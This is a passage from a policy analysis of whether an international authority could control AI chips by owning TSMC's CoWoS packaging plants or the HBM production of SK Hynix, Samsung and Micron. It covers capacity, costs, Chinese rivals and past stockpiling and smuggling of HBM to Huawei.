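The dies from a leading-edge fab are little use to an AI company until they are connected to memory. TSMC does this itself for most AI chips, in separate plants, using its CoWoS process. An authority that owned those plants would handle most of the world's large AI chips and not much else, and it could buy them for far less than the fabs. But packaging doesn't require machines as hard to build as ASML's, and several other companies already do similar work.

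### From interposer to tested package

The name CoWoS gives the order of assembly: chips go onto a wafer, and pieces of that wafer go onto a substrate. The main steps, which SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* and WikiChip describe, are these:

1. The plant makes interposers, many to a wafer. It etches deep holes in a blank silicon wafer, fills them with copper and prints layers of fine copper wiring on top.
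2. Machines place logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on each interposer. Thousands of tiny solder bumps under each part connect it to the wiring.
3. The plant fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer down to the copper-filled holes, adds larger bumps there and cuts the wafer into pieces.
4. It bonds each piece to a substrate, a small circuit board whose coarser wiring spreads the connections out.
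5. It adds a lid to carry away heat and tests the finished package.

Ordinary packaging skips the interposer and puts the die straight onto the substrate. That works for a phone processor, but an HBM stack has too many connections. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data lines, and they have to leave through one edge about 11 millimetres long. The number of lines that fit depends on how fine the wiring is. TSMC's *CoWoS®* gives the widths for its interposers, and the figure for an ordinary substrate is a typical one:

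| Base | Width of each line and gap | Lines across 11 mm in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substrate | About 10 micrometres | About 550 |
| Organic interposer (CoWoS-R) | 2 micrometres | About 2,750 |
| Silicon | Under 1 micrometre | Over 5,500 |

One layer of an ordinary substrate could therefore carry about a quarter of the data lines, and fewer once it includes the ground lines that shield them from one another. More layers would help, but the connections between layers also take up space, and an ordinary substrate can't match the close spacing of the bumps under an HBM stack.

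Interposers have also grown. A lithography machine prints a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, and TSMC's largest all-silicon interposers are 3.3 times that area, about 2,700 square millimetres. For larger packages TSMC uses CoWoS-L, which is mostly moulded resin with small silicon bridges where the dies meet. According to 张, Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the size of the field, which he thought no other company could do, and was developing ones 9 and 14 times the size.

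### Capacity since 2023

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so these figures come from analysts and the trade press:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month at TSMC |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (expected) | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 (reported) | At least 200,000 |
| 2028 (reported) | 260,000 |

The first three rows are the benchmarks Epoch AI used for its supply estimates. The 2026 range is from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The 2027 figure is from *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen 2026), which calls it market chatter. The 2028 figure is from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report.

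Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity within a year, and HBM became the tighter constraint. A shortage of leading-edge fabs would have taken much longer to relieve.

The packaging shortage persisted, however. In July 2026 Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In October Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described CoWoS as one of the tightest links in the supply chain. Cortex Advisory, a consultancy, had argued around the middle of the year that the real bottleneck was now HBM, because money and time can close a packaging gap. Wei is better placed to know how short of capacity his own plants are.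 But Cortex's general point about packaging still holds, since capacity was doubling again when Wei spoke and demand was growing faster.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast TSMC can expand. In June 2025 the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES projected 88,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, but TSMC is now on course for about 50% more.

### What a new line needs

A packaging line uses machines for etching, plating, cleaning, placing dies, grinding and testing. No company has a monopoly on these machines comparable to ASML's. TechSpot names GPTC and Scientech as likely suppliers of TSMC's wet-process equipment, which cleans and etches wafers with liquid chemicals. Besi in the Netherlands and ASMPT in Singapore sell machines that place and bond dies. The wiring on an interposer is coarse enough to make with older lithography machines, which Canon and Nikon also produce.

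Newly ordered equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive in July 2026, according to Chen, and eight months in October, according to Tom's Hardware. Wei said testers were also in short supply. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found that the shortage had spread to substrates and packaging materials.

TSMC's plant in Tainan gives a rough idea of how long it takes to bring a packaging plant into production. *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* (Chen and Shen, August 2024) reported that TSMC had just bought the building, a former display-panel factory. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported that small-scale production would start by the end of 2025, about 16 months after the purchase. Building from bare ground would take longer, and a company without TSMC's experience would also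 need more time. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four years.

The cost is also moderate. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, of which 10 to 20 percent, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, is for packaging, testing, masks and other items. Each year it is adding enough capacity to package another 60,000 to 70,000 wafers a month. Even if all that money went into packaging, a line for 10,000 wafers a month would cost about $1 billion to $2 billion. A 12-inch wafer holds about 17 interposers of 2,700 square millimetres, so such a line could package around 2 million large AI chips a year. It could easily handle Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies.

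A new owner of a packaging line could buy the machines more easily than it could achieve high yields. TSMC's CoWoS yields are above 98 percent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen 2026). A newcomer with a yield of 80 percent would throw away a fifth of the logic dies and HBM it received, and HBM alone makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. A commercial packager could hardly survive those losses, though a government that wanted AI chips badly enough could cover them.

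### What the owner could see and refuse

Owning the packaging plants would give the authority more precise control over orders than owning any other stage examined so far. A plant receives the logic dies and the memory as physical parts, and its engineers need the full layout to join them. They know how much silicon and how many HBM stacks go into each product, and they can count the packages that pass the final test.

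A designer who splits a large processor into small dies to evade a fab's size limit still has to join them at a packaging plant. The authority could limit the whole package, for example by setting a maximum logic area and a maximum number of HBM stacks, and check each order against those limits.

Side effects on other products would be small. By Epoch AI's first estimate, the four largest AI chip designers took over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, and some of the rest went into other companies' AI chips. Phones and ordinary PCs hardly use CoWoS. This is changing slightly, because AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, need more ordinary processors alongside the AI chips. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that this need will raise AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027. The authority would then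 have to decide whether a server processor bought for AI data centres counts as an AI product.

Closing the packaging plants would reduce sales of finished chips within about eight weeks, but it would not stop the fabs or the memory makers. Based on Epoch AI's figures for production lags, about eight weeks' output of logic dies is on its way from fab to package at any time, and this stock would grow every week after a closure. Anyone with a working packaging line could turn the dies into AI chips, so the authority would need custody of them, or at least a reliable count, while its own lines were idle.

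### Other companies that can package AI chips

TSMC's rivals in packaging are much stronger than its rivals in logic. The largest is ASE, also Taiwanese, which owns another big packager, SPIL. Amkor is American and has already packaged some of Nvidia's chips. In its June report, TrendForce expects such firms to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of similar capacity in 2026. That would give TSMC about 70 percent of the total, well below the 90 percent used to calculate the concentration score of 8,100 quoted earlier. At 70 percent, TSMC alone would contribute about 4,900 points to that score.

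Those 50,000 to 60,000 wafers are about as many as the world used each month for the AI chips of 2025. So if the authority bought only TSMC's plants and shut them, the outside packagers might in principle keep production near its 2025 level. They would fall short at first because some of their capacity handles work that TSMC passes on to them, customers would have to test their designs on the new lines, and the packagers might be unable to make the largest packages.

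ASE, SPIL and Amkor are gaining practice in advanced packaging because of the current shortage. TSMC's lines are full and it gives AI chips priority, so makers of server processors are taking their orders to these three firms, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). Zeng (2026), of the market researcher IDC, attributes ASE's growth mainly to TSMC's shortfall and outsourcing. Packaging server processors isn't quite the same job as packaging AI chips, because most server processors have no HBM, but much of the equipment and skill carries over.

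Intel's method, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate under the edges where dies meet. A newer version, EMIB-T, also passes power up through the bridges. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) reported that some cloud companies were considering EMIB-T because their own chips need ever larger packages. Its yield has reportedly improved a good deal since, and TrendForce adds that TSMC is working on something similar. But in September 2026 the electronics trade site I-Connect007 carried a TrendForce forecast that CoWoS-L would still be the mainstream method for AI chips through 2028.

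China has large packaging firms, including JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics. Huawei's 2025 output is the best evidence of what Chinese packagers can do. Most of Huawei's AI chips that year used TSMC dies, which Huawei could not send back to TSMC for packaging, so someone else joined them to HBM. The yields may have been poor, but China could package AI chips without TSMC while it still depended on foreign dies and, to a large extent, foreign memory.

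### Organic interposers, panels and wafer-scale chips

Some ways around CoWoS change the package. Since 2023, TMSC has sold an organic version, CoWoS-R, with copper wiring in a polymer instead of silicon. It can connect HBM, though with fewer lines per layer, so even a chip with HBM doesn't strictly need silicon for this wiring. A designer could also leave out HBM and put ordinary memory on the circuit board, which makes the chip slower but avoids the need for advanced packaging.

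Panel packaging replaces the round wafer with a rectangular sheet. According to TrendForce (2026), TSMC has settled on panels of 310 by 310 millimetres for its version, CoPoS, and plans pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. A panel of this size has room for 25 packages, compared with 17 of the same size on a wafer. Panels tend to warp, which makes it hard to place dies accurately.

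TrendForce's *FOPLP Heats Up* (2025) reported that ASE and Powertech, another Taiwanese packager, are also investing in panels. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen 2026) says that TSMC's whole supply chain for the method is under a gag order. TSMC presumably worries that its suppliers could pass on what they learn from it to competitors. If an authority bought the CoWoS plants but left panel development to private companies, it might own an outdated method by about 2029.

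Cerebras, an American chip company, avoids both HBM and the interposer. It leaves the dies on a wafer joined as a single chip and keeps data in memory built into the same silicon. This memory is very fast but takes up a lot of room. The company's third-generation chip, from 2024, has 44 gigabytes, whereas Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so matching one B300 package would take seven Cerebras wafers. That is a lot of leading-edge silicon, and TSMC makes the wafers. A chipmaker could therefore use wafer-scale chips to get around an authority that owned packaging, but not one that owned the fabs.

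TSMC's SoW-X is a different kind of wafer-scale product. It joins up to 16 of the largest possible logic dies and 80 HBM stacks on one wafer-sized base, according to I-Connect007's *Too Important to Ignore*. Because this is advanced packaging on a larger scale, an authority that owned the packaging stage would control it too.

### Separating the plants from TSMC's fabs

TSMC's packaging plants are in separate buildings, including ones in Zhunan, Tainan and Chiayi, so an authority could buy them without buying a fab. When an analyst asked Wei in July whether Intel's packaging might draw customers to Intel's fabs, he answered that wafers and packaging are "two different things", since otherwise ASE would be competing with TSMC in wafers too. AnandTech's *3DFabric* similarly says that one company can make the logic for a graphics processor with HBM, another the memory and a third the interposer.

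Separating the packaging plants from TSMC's fabs would still cause trouble. The bumps on a die have to match the interposer beneath it, so engineers on both sides share detailed design data. When a package fails, they have to find out which part was at fault, and someone has to pay for the memory and logic in it. One company can settle this internally, but an authority and TSMC would need a contract, and each would have a reason to blame the other. TSMC also moves money between fabs and packaging plants as bottlenecks shift, and a separate owner would need the same information about upcoming orders that TSMC has to plan its expansion.

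TSMC's interests are a bigger problem than any of this. Wafers bring in most of its revenue, and Wei said he welcomed Intel's EMIB-T because extra packaging capacity lets customers buy more TSMC wafers. TSMC would have the same reason to help ASE, Amkor and Intel if an authority started turning orders away. The HBM makers and every chip designer the authority had refused would also have reason to help. Unless the treaty bound all of them, the authority's own suppliers and customers would fund packaging capacity outside its control.

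Most of the plants are in Taiwan, so getting Taiwan's consent would be as much of a problem as it is with the fabs. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona, but for now it sends at least some of the dies it makes there to Taiwan for packaging. Any host government could cut the authority off from a plant it owned, as China did to the Dutch chip maker Nexperia in 2025 by blocking exports from its packaging plant in Guangdong.

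### The price of buying and the price of copying

Replacing TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 would cost roughly $13 billion to $27 billion, at $1 billion to $2 billion for every 10,000 wafers a month. TSMC would ask for more, because the plants are profitable and it needs them to sell wafers. Even at several times the replacement cost, the plants would cost less than buying ASML at €190 billion and far less than buying TSMC at $1.1 trillion.

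A rival could copy the authority's plants at about the same cost. Enough new capacity to package all the AI chips of 2025 would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, while the four largest designers spent $52 billion on chip components that year. The stage is easy to hand over because many firms sell the machines, the buildings are fairly ordinary, and engineers at several companies know most of the process. These conditions help a competitor as much as a new owner.

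A stage that is easy to transfer can still be hard to copy. ASML would be fairly simple to buy because it is one company with one headquarters, yet almost nobody can copy it. A buyer that keeps the existing staff can take over knowledge that no outsider could reproduce. The trade-off between ease of transfer and difficulty of copying is severe in packaging because much less of the stage's value depends on such knowledge. The main exception is TSMC's lead in very large packages, which could grow if AI chips come to need packages 9 or 14 times the size of the lithography field.

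The authority's control would last longer if it bought more of the plants. If it owned only TSMC's, it could cut supply sharply within two or three months, but outside packagers would begin to make up the shortfall almost at once. If it also owned the advanced lines of ASE, Amkor and Intel, it could stop most production outside China until somebody built new lines, which would probably take a year to a year and a half. That is long enough to matter in an emergency but too short for a policy meant to last a decade.

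Banning all other advanced packaging would lengthen that period and restore a weaker form of the 1946 plan's danger signal. Packaging plants are easier to hide than leading-edge fabs because they are smaller and need no EUV machines, and a line for server processors may look much like a line for AI chips from outside. Inspectors would have to go inside to check whether a plant was mounting HBM. Tracking the HBM itself might work better, because an unlawful plant could buy its machines from many suppliers but its HBM from only three large memory makers.

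## High-bandwidth memory factories

An authority that owned the HBM production of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could cut off the supply to packaging plants it didn't own, while disrupting few customers outside AI. But the three companies make HBM as a sideline to ordinary memory, on many of the same machines, and buyers can stockpile or resell finished stacks.

### How memory limits the speed of a model

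A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, the chip must read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, along with stored data about the conversation so far, called the KV cache. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. How fast a model writes therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

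Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and stores each in half a byte, so that together they take up 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which delivers 8 terabytes a second. For a single user, ignoring the KV cache, its top speed is:

8,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 100 gigabytes per token = 80 tokens per second

The B300's arithmetic units could in theory handle about 34,000 tokens a second, so they would spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, because one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each of them. But every conversation needs its own KV cache, and if each cache takes 2 gigabytes, the B300 has room for 94 conversations. Reading its full memory takes 36 milliseconds, so each user gets about 28 tokens a second and the chip produces about 2,600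 in total.

Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably has no HBM, has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. With the same model loaded, it has room for only 14 conversations and would produce 175 tokens a second in total. The B300 has five times the bandwidth but produces 15 times as much text, because it can also serve more users at once. Spreading the model over several chips would bring the difference in output closer to fivefold, though the chips would then have to exchange more data.

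Memory bandwidth matters less when a chip processes a user's prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so it can read the parameters once for thousands of tokens.

### How a factory makes HBM

HBM gets its bandwidth from having many wires, each running at a modest speed. An ordinary memory module has 64 data lines, while a stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, has more than 1,000. These lines have to reach every die in the stack, and much of the work of making HBM is running them through the silicon.

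The factory first makes DRAM wafers, mostly with the machines it uses for ordinary memory. It then etches narrow holes into the dies and fills them with copper to make the vertical connections. It glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds the back until the copper shows, and adds tiny solder bumps to both faces. After cutting the wafer up, it stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die, a logic chip that carries data between the stack and the AI chip.

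The companies bond the layers differently. SK Hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with resin. Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer in turn, with a film between the dies. Patel and colleagues consider SK Hynix's method much more productive and better at carrying away heat.

A single bad bond can ruin a stack. If 99 percent of bonds succeed, 92 percent of eight-high stacks will work and 89 percent of twelve-high ones. Real losses are larger because small misalignments add up. The vertical connections also take up space. SK Hynix's DDR4, a commodity memory, holds 85 percent more data per square millimetre than its HBM3. The failed stacks and lost space help explain why a bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of commodity memory.

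To convert an ordinary memory line to HBM, a company mainly adds machines for the vertical connections and the extra bumps. It can return the line to ordinary memory by no longer using those machines. SK Hynix had trouble with HBM4's data signals in 2026, and TrendForce reported in June that the company had switched some capacity to ordinary server and low-power memory, according to 권.

### SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron in late 2026

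These companies are much larger than their HBM businesses. The revenue figures below come from TrendForce, as reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). The capacity estimates come from *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), and the HBM shares are the Counterpoint figures quoted earlier.

| Company | Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | Revenue from all DRAM, Q3 2026 | DRAM wafers a month, end of 2026 |
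|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 50% | $55.3 billion | 595,000 |
| Samsung | 33% | $72.8 billion | 720,000 |
| Micron | 18% | $39.8 billion | 385,000 |

By Bernstein's rough estimates for the third quarter, HBM would be only about 12 percent of Samsung's DRAM revenue and 14 percent of SK Hynix's. HBM takes up a larger share of wafers than of revenue because ordinary memory has become so expensive. Wang and colleagues' forecasts imply that HBM will use between a quarter and a third of the world's DRAM wafers in 2028.

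Samsung began volume shipments of HBM4 in February 2026 and sent customers samples of its successor, HBM4E, in May. A signal problem delayed SK Hynix's volume production of HBM4 to the third quarter. In June, Nvidia certified HBM4 from all three makers for Rubin. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* gives early estimates that SK Hynix would supply 60 to 70 percent of Rubin's memory and Samsung 20 to 30 percent. The Swiss bank UBS expects Samsung to lead slightly in 2027, with 41 percent of all HBM by storage capacity to SK Hynix's 39 percent.

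All three manufacturers still struggle with HBM4. Dies crack and overheat in twelve-high stacks. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip will probably use twelve-high stacks instead of sixteen-high, partly because taller stacks would waste more of the scarce wafers.

### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tightest constraint on AI chips in 2025 as packaging capacity caught up. American designers could finish more chips, and each new chip needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 has about twice as much as the H200, which has 141 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of component costs rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds by the end of 2025.

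By spring 2026, buyers were offering to pay for new factories. The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that customers had proposed investing in dedicated production lines and buying EUV machines for SK Hynix. Suppliers and customers had also discussed prepayments of 30 to 40 percent. SK Hynix was cautious because it had plenty of cash and did not want to tie itself to particular buyers or promise them lower prices. One of these people said SK Hynix's available capacity was "essentially zero".

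SK hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years and with deposits to make sure the customers buy. 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, reports that these contracts cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. An authority would inherit the contracts, much as it would inherit ASML's order book.

New factories will take years to relieve the shortage. In August SK Hynix (2026) announced two more fabs, in Yongin and Cheongju, for 54 trillion won, about $41 billion at October's exchange rate. It had already brought its Yongin plan forward by 12 years and still expected to fall short of demand, according to Wang's *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix files to raise up to 29 billion in Nasdaq listing* reports that an earlier Yongin fab and a packaging plant in Cheongju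 will reach volume production in 2027.

### What the owner could limit

An authority that owned all three companies' HBM production could limit AI chips by limiting stacks, because almost all of them go into AI chips. Unlike the owner of a leading-edge fab, it would not need to work out what each customer was making. If it stopped shipping stacks, sales of finished chips would fall after about eight weeks. If it instead stopped only new wafer starts, sales would fall after about five months, judging by the production lag Epoch AI uses for HBM.

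The authority could then use the wafers for ordinary memory. A wafer yields about three times as many bits of ordinary memory as of HBM, and PC and phone makers badly need them. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter of 2026, partly because these manufacturers can hardly afford further increases. Cutting HBM production would therefore help a large industry, whereas closing a leading-edge fab would hurt it.

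A cut in HBM would reduce computing power by a smaller proportion, however, because designers can put less memory on each chip. Nvidia originally planned 1 terabyte for Rubin Ultra but is reportedly considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because of the shortage. A chip with less memory would be somewhat less useful, since it could hold only smaller models or fewer conversations.

Buying only one company would achieve much less. Samsung more than doubled its share of HBM revenue in a year, mostly by taking share from SK Hynix. Nvidia now has three certified suppliers, so it could shift orders away from whichever one the authority owned, to the extent that the others had capacity.

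### The stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024

The owner of an HBM factory can refuse a customer but has little control over what happens to stacks after selling them. For example, the US Commerce Department announced limits on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in the month between. It estimates that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in total, and that all suppliers together shipped 13 million.

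Buyers paid about $1.4 billion for the December shipments, or roughly $200 a stack. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so 7 million stacks would supply 875,000 chips, or about 700,000 if a fifth failed in packaging. The lower figure is nearly as many as all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that four fifths of the whole stockpile went to Huawei, and estimates that enough was left at the start of 2026 for another 280,000 910Cs. The hurried sales in December thus helped supply Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, for about two years.

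An international authority could have stopped these shipments, since Samsung knew it was selling to Chinese customers. The limits took effect only after the stacks were already in China. Samsung had a strong commercial reason to sell, because it had failed to get its HBM into most Western AI chips. The authority would not have had that reason unless it needed the revenue.

HBM can still be diverted after it has been put into a package. Patel and colleagues describe intermediaries who sent non-functional chips carrying HBM to China, where buyers could remove the stacks and reuse them. They believe this scheme has stopped, but Wang and colleagues report that some Chinese companies still get HBM through foreign offices and partner firms.

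Cortex Advisory, the consultancy behind the TechSoda article, argues that HBM is a custom part tied to one generation of AI chip, because the memory has to match the chip's connections and timing. This is increasingly true of Nvidia's newest products, since Nvidia is developing its own base dies for HBM, and a stack built on one would be of little use to another designer. But Samsung's shipments were mostly HBM2E, an old, standardized generation, and a designer with no better supply can build a chip around whatever memory it has in stock.

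An authority could keep ownership of its memory stacks until a packaging plant had mounted them, and compare the number delivered with the number of finished packages. It might also design the base dies not to work with unapproved chips, though engineers might defeat such a lock, just as they might defeat one on a lithography machine. Stockpiling before a treaty would be harder now than in 2024, when Samsung had HBM that few Western customers wanted. With every maker sold out, a company could build up a large stock only by making fewer chips in the meantime.

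### Taking over three memory makers

Memory is now one of the most expensive stages to buy. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company's revenue passed 100 trillion won ($75 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 80 percent, or about $60 billion in operating profit. Even at only five times a year of such profits, SK Hynix would cost $1.2 trillion, slightly more than the estimate for TSMC above. Memory profits have always risen and fallen sharply, so an authority that bought now might pay far too much.

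The authority would also acquire a huge business in ordinary memory. The part it wants is a small share of what the owners would lose, and Hancock made a similar objection to taking over mines that produced uranium alongside vanadium. South Korea would have to give up control of two of its most important companies. Micron is American but makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so more than two governments would have some power over the plants.

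A cheaper plan would leave ordinary memory production with its current owners. The authority would take over the lines that add vertical connections and the plants that stack the dies, and buy DRAM wafers from the three companies. It would control the total number of stacks without running the rest of the memory industry. The companies would still have to design their dies for stacking, because the layout of the vertical connections determines how well power reaches the top of the stack. They would also know enough to build new HBM lines, so the treaty would have to forbid them from doing so.

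HBM makers depend on some small suppliers too. Hanmi, a South Korean company, had a near monopoly on the machines that bond the dies. In spring 2025 it withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's fabs after SK Hynix placed a large order with a competitor. Patel and colleagues thought that within months, or even weeks, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main products. SK Hynix then placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers came back. This forecast is better evidence of how fast a loss of servicing can reduce output than anything from China's DUV machines, although the dispute ended before production stopped. Other companies are now improving their own bonding machines, so Hanmi may not keep this much power for long.

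### Chinese HBM

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main threat to the three companies' position. Wang and colleagues expect it to have 350,000 wafers a month of DRAM capacity at the end of 2026, only slightly less than Micron. Very little of that goes into HBM:

| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 30,000 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 55,000 |
| 2028 (forecast) | 100,000 |

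CXMT also wastes much of what it makes. Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of the dies for its eight-high HBM3 work and that 70 percent of stacking succeeds, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. Twelve-high stacks would have a lower yield. In mid-2026 Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production that year. A few months later The Investor cited a report that CXMT had begun making small quantities of the newer HBM3E, which Alibaba's chip unit and the chip designer Cambricon were testing. CXMT planned to expand production in 2027. Both reports could be true if CXMT is giving up on HBM3, which Wang and colleagues think is increasingly likely.

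Forecasts of Chinese HBM production have been too high before. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues, who like Wang write for SemiAnalysis, expected CXMT's capacity for vertical connections to match Micron's by the end of the year. The delay is partly because CXMT earns much more from ordinary memory than from HBM and gets over three times as many bits of it from each wafer. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing doesn't mention HBM.

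The Chinese government could tell CXMT to prioritize HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 12 percent of the world's HBM wafers by 2028 while using only a fifth of its own 500,000 wafers for HBM. If it used them all, its share would be about 40 percent, though it would need many more machines for vertical connections and stacking, and fewer of its stacks would work. The three established makers might then keep 60 percent of HBM wafers against a state that ignored cost, which is a rough equivalent, for this one stage, of the figure Groves calculated for uranium.

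CXMT's history suggests that a newcomer would need roughly a decade to copy an existing memory maker, and that China is already through most of that decade. CXMT started in 2016 with patents and technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and it hired former Qimonda engineers who knew which designs would survive mass production. It also recruited in South Korea and Taiwan, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. State investors in the city of Hefei paid about 80 percent of the first phase's cost. CXMT made its first annual profit only in 2025, after cumulative losses of about 37 billion yuan.

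Huawei is also developing its own memory. XMC, a company in Wuhan, makes the wafers, and SJSemi packages them. Epoch AI assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that Huawei designed its Ascend 950 chips for proprietary types of memory, and that Chinese firms including Naura are developing the machines to assemble HBM stacks.

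### AI chips without HBM

A designer can avoid HBM altogether by using memory made for other products. LPDDR is the low-power memory in phones, and GDDR is the memory in gaming graphics cards. A third option is SRAM, the memory that Cerebras builds into its wafer-scale chips. The alternatives compare as follows, using the 100-gigabyte model from the earlier example:

| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Chips needed to hold the model |
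|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | GDDR7 | 96 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 3 |

LPDDR and GDDR provide about a fifth of the B300's bandwidth. Both come from ordinary memory production lines, so an authority that owned only HBM lines could not withhold them. SRAM is far faster than HBM but has less capacity.

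In September 2025 Patel and colleagues judged LPDDR and GDDR unsuitable for leading language models, both for serving many users and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning requires generating a lot of text, so low bandwidth slows it too. Huawei got around part of the problem by splitting the work between two chips. It intends the 950PR mainly for reading prompts, where bandwidth matters less, and reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which writes the answers and has 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth. This makes scarce HBM go further, but Huawei still needs some to produce text quickly.

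### How much HBM limits Huawei

Patel and colleagues estimated that a shortage of HBM limited Huawei to 805,000 AI chips in 2025, though it had enough logic dies for 1,175,000. For 2026, they expected enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, whereas Huawei could make over 5 million if memory were plentiful. The 5 million figure assumes SMIC would devote all its leading-edge capacity to AI chips, which is very unlikely while phone makers also need dies.

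A later estimate from Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production by where the memory came from:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the 2024 stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million agrees with Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The smuggling numbers are very uncertain, because Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. The estimate for Chinese HBM is close to the earlier forecast, but this is limited confirmation because Epoch took CXMT's wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis.

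Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The 240,000 with Chinese HBM contribute the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s, or a seventh of the total. If an authority had taken control of foreign HBM before the stockpiling began, Huawei would have made over 500,000 fewer of these chips, but it could still have made the 950PR. Half its chips in 2026 use a bypass that SemiAnalysis had considered inadequate a year earlier.

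Nvidia's output in 2026 is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's is less than 4 percent of that, even with the stockpile and the smuggling. If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it in 2028. The smuggling would cost over $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

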